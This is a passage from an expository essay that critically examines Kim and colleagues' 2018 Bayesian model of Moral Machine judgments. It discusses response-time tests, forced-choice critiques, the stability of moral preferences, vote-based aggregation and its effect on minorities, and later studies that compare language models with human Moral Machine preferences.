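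The theory behind the model gives groups a larger role. In *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describes a learner in the simulated two-group society from the 2017 paper. The learner mostly observed its relatives and other members of its own group, so it inferred their weights quickly but remained very uncertain about the other group's. Kleiman-Weiner says hierarchical models help by pooling a few ambiguous observations from different contexts, which improves learning in all of them. How much it improves depends on how similar the contexts are. The simulation had the advantage that real groups were built into it. Visitors to Moral Machine can be grouped by location, but their values may not vary by location.

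### Response times

Kim and colleagues also tested the model against response times, which it had not been fitted to. Earlier studies of choices between two options had found that people answer more slowly when the evidence for either option is weak. If the model describes moral decisions well, people should therefore take longer on dilemmas where it gives the two options similar scores.

The test used 22,451 judgments by 1,727 visitors from the United States. The researchers removed answers that took more than 120 seconds, because people could leave the website in the middle of a dilemma and come back later. They estimated each visitor's weights, used them to calculate the probability $p$ of swerving in each dilemma, and defined the certainty of decision as $|p - 0.5|$. For example, a 0.60 probability of swerving gives a certainty of 0.10, and a 0.95 probability gives 0.45.

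On average, people answered more slowly when the model's predictions were less certain. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the model as an account of how people resolve dilemmas, and they write in the published abstract that it "can predict the difficulty of moral dilemmas from limited data". The pattern is good evidence that the weights capture something about difficulty, since the model was not fitted to response times. It is weaker evidence that people add up weights in their heads, because many other models would also rate a choice between a child and a cat as easy and a choice between two similar adults as hard.

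The number of characters in a dilemma might also explain some of the pattern. A dilemma can involve two characters or ten, and ten take longer to inspect. This would exaggerate the pattern if dilemmas with more characters also tended to be more closely balanced, as they might when each side mixes characters whose features cancel out.

But crowding can also make the relationship between certainty and speed appear weaker than it is. Suppose the scores of one girl and one old woman differ by 0.4, which gives a certainty of about 0.10. With five girls against five old women, the difference is 2.0 and the certainty is about 0.38. The crowded dilemma then counts as much easier in the model, although people need more time to look at it. Comparing only dilemmas with the same number of characters would remove the effect of crowding, but Kim and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

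Differences between people also complicate the result. Someone who clicks through the session at random answers quickly, and the model's certainty about their choices will usually be low, so such visitors would partly hide the pattern. Visitors with firm opinions may be both fast and consistent, which would strengthen the pattern even if no individual slowed down for hard dilemmas. Comparing each person's slow answers with their own fast ones would remove both effects.

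### Learning from hesitation

The 2018 paper uses response times only to check the model, but Kim and colleagues planned to use them for learning too. A choice reveals which outcome a person prefers, and a quick choice suggests that the preference is strong. Besides abstraction, Kim's thesis adds response times and the relationship between individuals and their society as mechanisms for rapid learning. It proposes two Bayesian models of these mechanisms and uses Moral Machine data to show what the mechanisms contribute.

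Drift-diffusion models show why the extra information is useful. They assume that evidence builds up noisily until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each choice. In the simplest version, evidence grows at an average rate $v$ and the thresholds lie at a distance $a$ on either side of the starting point. A cautious person has a larger $a$. The probability of swerving and the average decision time are then:

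$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is the sigmoid from the 2018 model, with $2av$ in place of the difference in score, so we can infer only the product of $a$ and $v$ from choices. For example, a hasty visitor with $a = 1$ and $v = 1$ and a cautious one with $a = 2$ and $v = 0.5$ would both swerve 88% of the time, and the 2018 model would give them the same score. But the hasty visitor would need 0.76 units of time on average and the cautious one about 3.05. Response times can therefore help to distinguish a strong preference from a careful decision. Kim and colleagues report that their own drift-diffusion model predicted both choices and reaction times.

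In the 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues also argue that when someone takes a long time and then makes what seems to be the wrong decision, an AI system should infer that the person probably made a mistake, rather than that they have bad values. This is reasonable when the delay comes from confusion. But people also slow down to think, and a choice they make after a long pause may be the one they would defend, even if it departs from their usual pattern.

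## From predicted judgments to values a machine could act on

Even if the 2018 model predicted every visitor's choices perfectly, a carmaker would need more than its predictions to justify putting the weights into a car. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People's choices in the game reveal their moral weights.
2. Those weights also hold in other situations.
3. There is a fair way to combine many people's weights.
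4. A machine should act on what people prefer.

The tests in the 2018 paper bear only on the first.

### What a forced choice reveals

Moral Machine visitors have to choose which of two groups to save. Someone who thinks a car should ignore sex still has to choose between the man and the woman, and may save the woman every time for lack of a better reason. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of this forced choice with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose between two policies for self-driving cars, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

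If we fitted a single set of weights to the forced answers, a woman would score about 2.0 points more than a man, because that difference gives a probability of 0.877. Yet almost everyone who could choose to treat them equally did so. Fitting a sigmoid turns consistent choices into large differences in weight, so a tiebreaker that most people share looks like a firm moral view.

The Moral Machine team objected to the wording. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. One could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had also tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality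 fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

The reply also included new data. After their thirteen dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of nine preferences, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 of them moved at least one. They still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equality. The results of the two methods clearly differed only for social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equality.

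Each slider started at the website's estimate of that visitor's preference, which may have kept people close to their earlier answers. This makes the disagreement about status more convincing and the agreement about age less so. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, so the preference for the young is still in dispute. Awad and colleagues concede that the dilemmas gave individuals no way to state a preference for equality. The 2018 model has the same limitation, and its weights for executives and homeless people are an especially doubtful guide to what people would endorse.

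### Would people choose the same way again?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time. In the larger of the two studies, 52 participants answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. When nearly everyone chose the same patient, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial comparisons, they did so only 86% to 88% of the time.

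Few of these reversals came from pressing the wrong button. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, and their answers were less stable when a simple additive model of their preferences gave the two patients similar scores.

This partly supports the 2018 model, whose sigmoid predicts that people will waver when the scores are close. But the model assumes that the weights stay fixed. To test a similar assumption, Boerstler and colleagues fitted separate models to each session and compared their predictions for every possible pair of patients. Linear models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 82.7% of pairs, compared with 77.7% for models of two different people.

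Some of the disagreement between sessions had causes other than people changing their minds. The researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, and models of their separate sessions agreed on only 89.3% of pairs. A session of about 60 comparisons was evidently too short to identify even a perfectly consistent person's rule, and a Moral Machine session has only thirteen. Kidney allocation is a different task from the Moral Machine's, but Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of trolley-style dilemmas in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment.

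### From the game to other situations

Kim and colleagues learned and tested their weights on the same kind of data. They proposed trying the model on other kinds of dilemma, and argued that success would show that human-like ethical AI "does not need to be domain specific".

One difficulty is that a feature can stand for different things in different settings. Suppose a visitor spares the young because they have more years left to live. Moral Machine doesn't separate youth from remaining years, so the model puts the whole preference into the weight on youth. Boerstler and colleagues described patients by how many years of life they would gain from a transplant. There, the same visitor might care a lot about years gained and not at all about age. A machine that carried over the weight on youth would favour a young patient over an older one even if each would gain ten years.

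However, the weights don't have to be identical to be useful. A hierarchical model could treat the weights for cars and kidneys as separate but correlated, just as the 2018 model treats infancy and pregnancy. Researchers could estimate that correlation by giving the same people both kinds of dilemma. If it were close to zero, the weights from the game would not help predict people's judgments about kidneys.

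Even real driving differs from the game, because a car would have to compare, say, a 30% chance of killing a child with a 60% chance of injuring two adults. The game's outcomes are certain deaths, so the weights learned from it don't cover injuries. Multiplying each outcome's score by its probability would also require assuming that people are neutral about risk on the scale of these scores.

### A system that averages 1.3 million people

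Kim and colleagues left aggregation out of their paper and pointed to a system that three of them had helped to design. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that when nobody can specify the correct ethical principles, a machine can fall back on an aggregate of people's opinions. They would use it only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma, and every legal rule that might settle it, had failed. Their system has four steps:

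1. **Data collection.** People compare pairs of outcomes. The team used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors.
2. **Learning.** The system estimates a separate set of 23 weights for each person, and scores outcomes with a weighted sum, as the 2018 model does.
3. **Summarization.** It averages everyone's weights into one set, so that a car doesn't have to consult a million models in a split second.
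4. **Aggregation.** When a dilemma arises, it applies a voting rule to the preferences that the averaged weights imply.

Choosing a voting rule is normally contentious because different rules can pick different winners from the same votes, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice hardly matters in their system. If outcome A scores higher than outcome B under the averaged weights, any ranking with A above B is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. Common voting rules treat all voters and all outcomes alike, and never penalise an outcome for moving up in someone's ranking. Every such rule therefore has the highest-scoring outcome among its winners, so the car can simply pick that outcome.

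The proof applies to the averaged model, though, and averaging has already settled the disagreements between people. Suppose two people favour swerving by 0.5 points each and a third favours staying by 2. A majority vote would make the car swerve, but the average favours staying by about 0.33 points, so the system would make it stay. The third person may care more than the other two, or may just answer more consistently. Kim and colleagues write that the system "ensures global utility maximization", but this holds only if one person's points are worth the same as another's.

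To test the system, the team compared its decisions with votes by the individual models, in which each model voted at random according to its probabilities. The two agreed in 98.2% of 3,000 cases with two outcomes, and in 95.1% with ten, so averaging loses little compared with this kind of vote. In the example above, such a vote would also favour staying, by about 53% to 47%, because the two people with weak preferences would sometimes vote against those preferences. The test can't show whether the models represent the voters correctly. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together.

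They also acknowledge that about 14 comparisons per person may be too few. In a simulation with ten features and five outcomes to choose from, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per person and 92.4% with 100. A later version of the paper recommends the hierarchical approach of Kim and colleagues for sparse data. That approach gives better estimates of individuals, which the voting system can then turn into a decision.

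The group norm is an average of people's weights, estimated to predict the judgments of the group's members. The norm of 99 Danish visitors is a sensible first guess at a hundredth visitor's weights, and it would be just as useful for prediction if all of them thought cars should ignore that norm. To turn it into a policy, someone has to decide whose weights belong in the average and why those who disagree should accept the result.

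### What averaging does to minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine that average in a simplified society of two groups, where the members of each group agree with one another. They represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1 in the space of features. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the share on which the groups disagree is the angle between the arrows divided by 180°.

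Let $\alpha$ be the minority's share of the population and $\varphi$ the angle between the two arrows. The averaged arrow lies at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's, and the minority gets its way in a fraction $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputed dilemmas:

$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

With a minority of 30% and an angle of 90°, $\psi$ is about 23°, so the minority wins 26% of disputes. At 150°, where the groups disagree on most dilemmas, it wins about 13%. The minority therefore wins less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as the angle widens.

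The result is worse for the minority if people misreport their weights to pull the average their way. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its true preferences exactly. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever an equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to misreport because their answers did not control any cars, but they would have a reason if carmakers used the answers.

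Defenders of averaging can reply that voting on each dilemma separately would be harsher on the minority. With these two groups, the majority would win every vote, even if everyone voted honestly. The majority would also prevail in every dilemma if the system used the median of each weight instead of the mean. Picking one person at random and using that person's weights would give the minority influence in proportion to its size and remove any reason to lie, but it would leave a life-and-death policy to chance. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and suggest combining votes with discussion among the people affected.

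Partial pooling has little effect on the group average, but it complicates the random method. If the lottery picked someone from the minority, the machine would use weights that pooling had already shifted toward the majority's.

### From what people prefer to what a machine should do

None of this establishes that a machine *should* do what people prefer. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises this objection to Kim and colleagues' model. When philosophers call an action right because it maximizes utility, they use "utility" to mean something valuable in itself, such as happiness. The utility in the 2018 model only measures what individuals prefer. Using the same word for both makes the move from prediction to ethics seem easier to justify than it is.

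Combining many judgments does not make them correct either. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral judgments with the guesses in a famous contest to estimate an ox's weight, which averaged very near the truth. Anyone can check the weight of an ox. Averaging can cancel errors that people make independently, but it preserves prejudices that they share. The paper's example is hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

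Noothigattu and colleagues could answer that ethicists have disagreed for centuries and a car has to do something. This is a fair reply for dilemmas that no accepted principle settles, but it is weaker where the public disagrees with an existing principle. For instance, a German commission on self-driving cars prohibited the cars from choosing victims by age, while surveys find that the public would usually spare the young.

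Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, use this conflict to illustrate a different approach. They distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, from normative ethics, the study of what is right. Their method adapts reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers compare general principles with judgments about particular cases and revise one or the other until they fit. In the computational version, researchers write the principles as formulas or code, measure the judgments with surveys, and look for test cases where the two conflict. The paper cites the 2018 model as one of several formal accounts of how people learn and weigh moral principles. The model therefore supplies descriptive evidence for this process but doesn't decide the outcome.

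In kidney allocation, for example, researchers can first ask the public which features are morally relevant, such as urgency, and which are not, such as race. They then estimate weights for the relevant features and adjust them using evidence about what people would choose without bias. In Moral Machine, the first step would have let people rule out gender or status before anyone estimated a weight for it.

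The 2018 model's readable weights would help with such revisions, but deleting one is not enough. An engineer following the German rule could set the weights on being young and being old to zero, but the weight on infancy would still raise a baby's score. If the engineer removed the features for youth and old age before fitting the model, the weight on infancy might come to reflect part of the preference for the young. Someone would have to check the car's decisions as well as its weights.

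Reflective equilibrium also leaves open which side should revise its view when the public wants to spare the young and a commission forbids it. Awad and colleagues recognise that researchers from rich Western countries may dominate the process and produce solutions that may not represent the rest of the world.

### Moral Machine and value learning after 2018

Value learning means using human choices or judgments to infer what an AI system should aim for. Kim and colleagues wanted to learn moral weights from people's choices and give those weights to a machine. Several later studies instead use the Moral Machine data to measure how closely language models already match human preferences.

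*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 language models on 460 dilemmas translated into 107 languages. It summarised each model's answers as six percentages, such as how often the model spared the young, and measured how far these were from the human figures. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, came reasonably close. On average, alignment was no worse in languages with fewer speakers. The models tested are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The paper cites the 2018 model as evidence that moral preferences depend on culture, but does not use it.

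*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* found that larger models match human preferences better, and that the improvement follows a power law.

A model that is closer to the human average is not necessarily better. Suppose 80% of people would spare the young. A model that always spares them agrees with the majority in every case, but its score is 0.2 away from the human figure. To match people exactly, it would have to let the young die in a fifth of the dilemmas. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4o Mini, the model furthest from human preferences, was that far away partly because it made uniform choices, such as always saving humans before animals. They describe the human data as a record of what people choose, not a guide to how systems should act.

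*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) starts from values instead of choices. Researchers trained language-model agents on different normative preferences, then compared the agents' answers to Moral Machine dilemmas with human judgments. Because the values in this approach come from the developer and not from a survey, the developer has to defend them openly.

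The 2018 model is also mathematically similar to a common method for training language models. Developers often fit a reward model, which scores possible answers, to people's choices between pairs of answers, using the same sigmoid of a difference in score. The formula dates to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, so the similarity is not evidence of influence. Developers also face sparse data, so they have to choose between one model for everyone, a separate model for each person, and partial pooling.

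Besides pooling, developers can ask each person more questions, or better ones. In a food-donation project that Noothigattu and colleagues describe, many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of their preferences predicted about 90% of choices. Active learning tries to reach such accuracy with fewer questions by choosing each one for how much its answer would reveal. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cautions that its effectiveness depends on the assumptions made about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary. A system that assumes people have fixed additive weights will choose questions that help estimate those weights, and may never ask one that would show that a person has no such weights.
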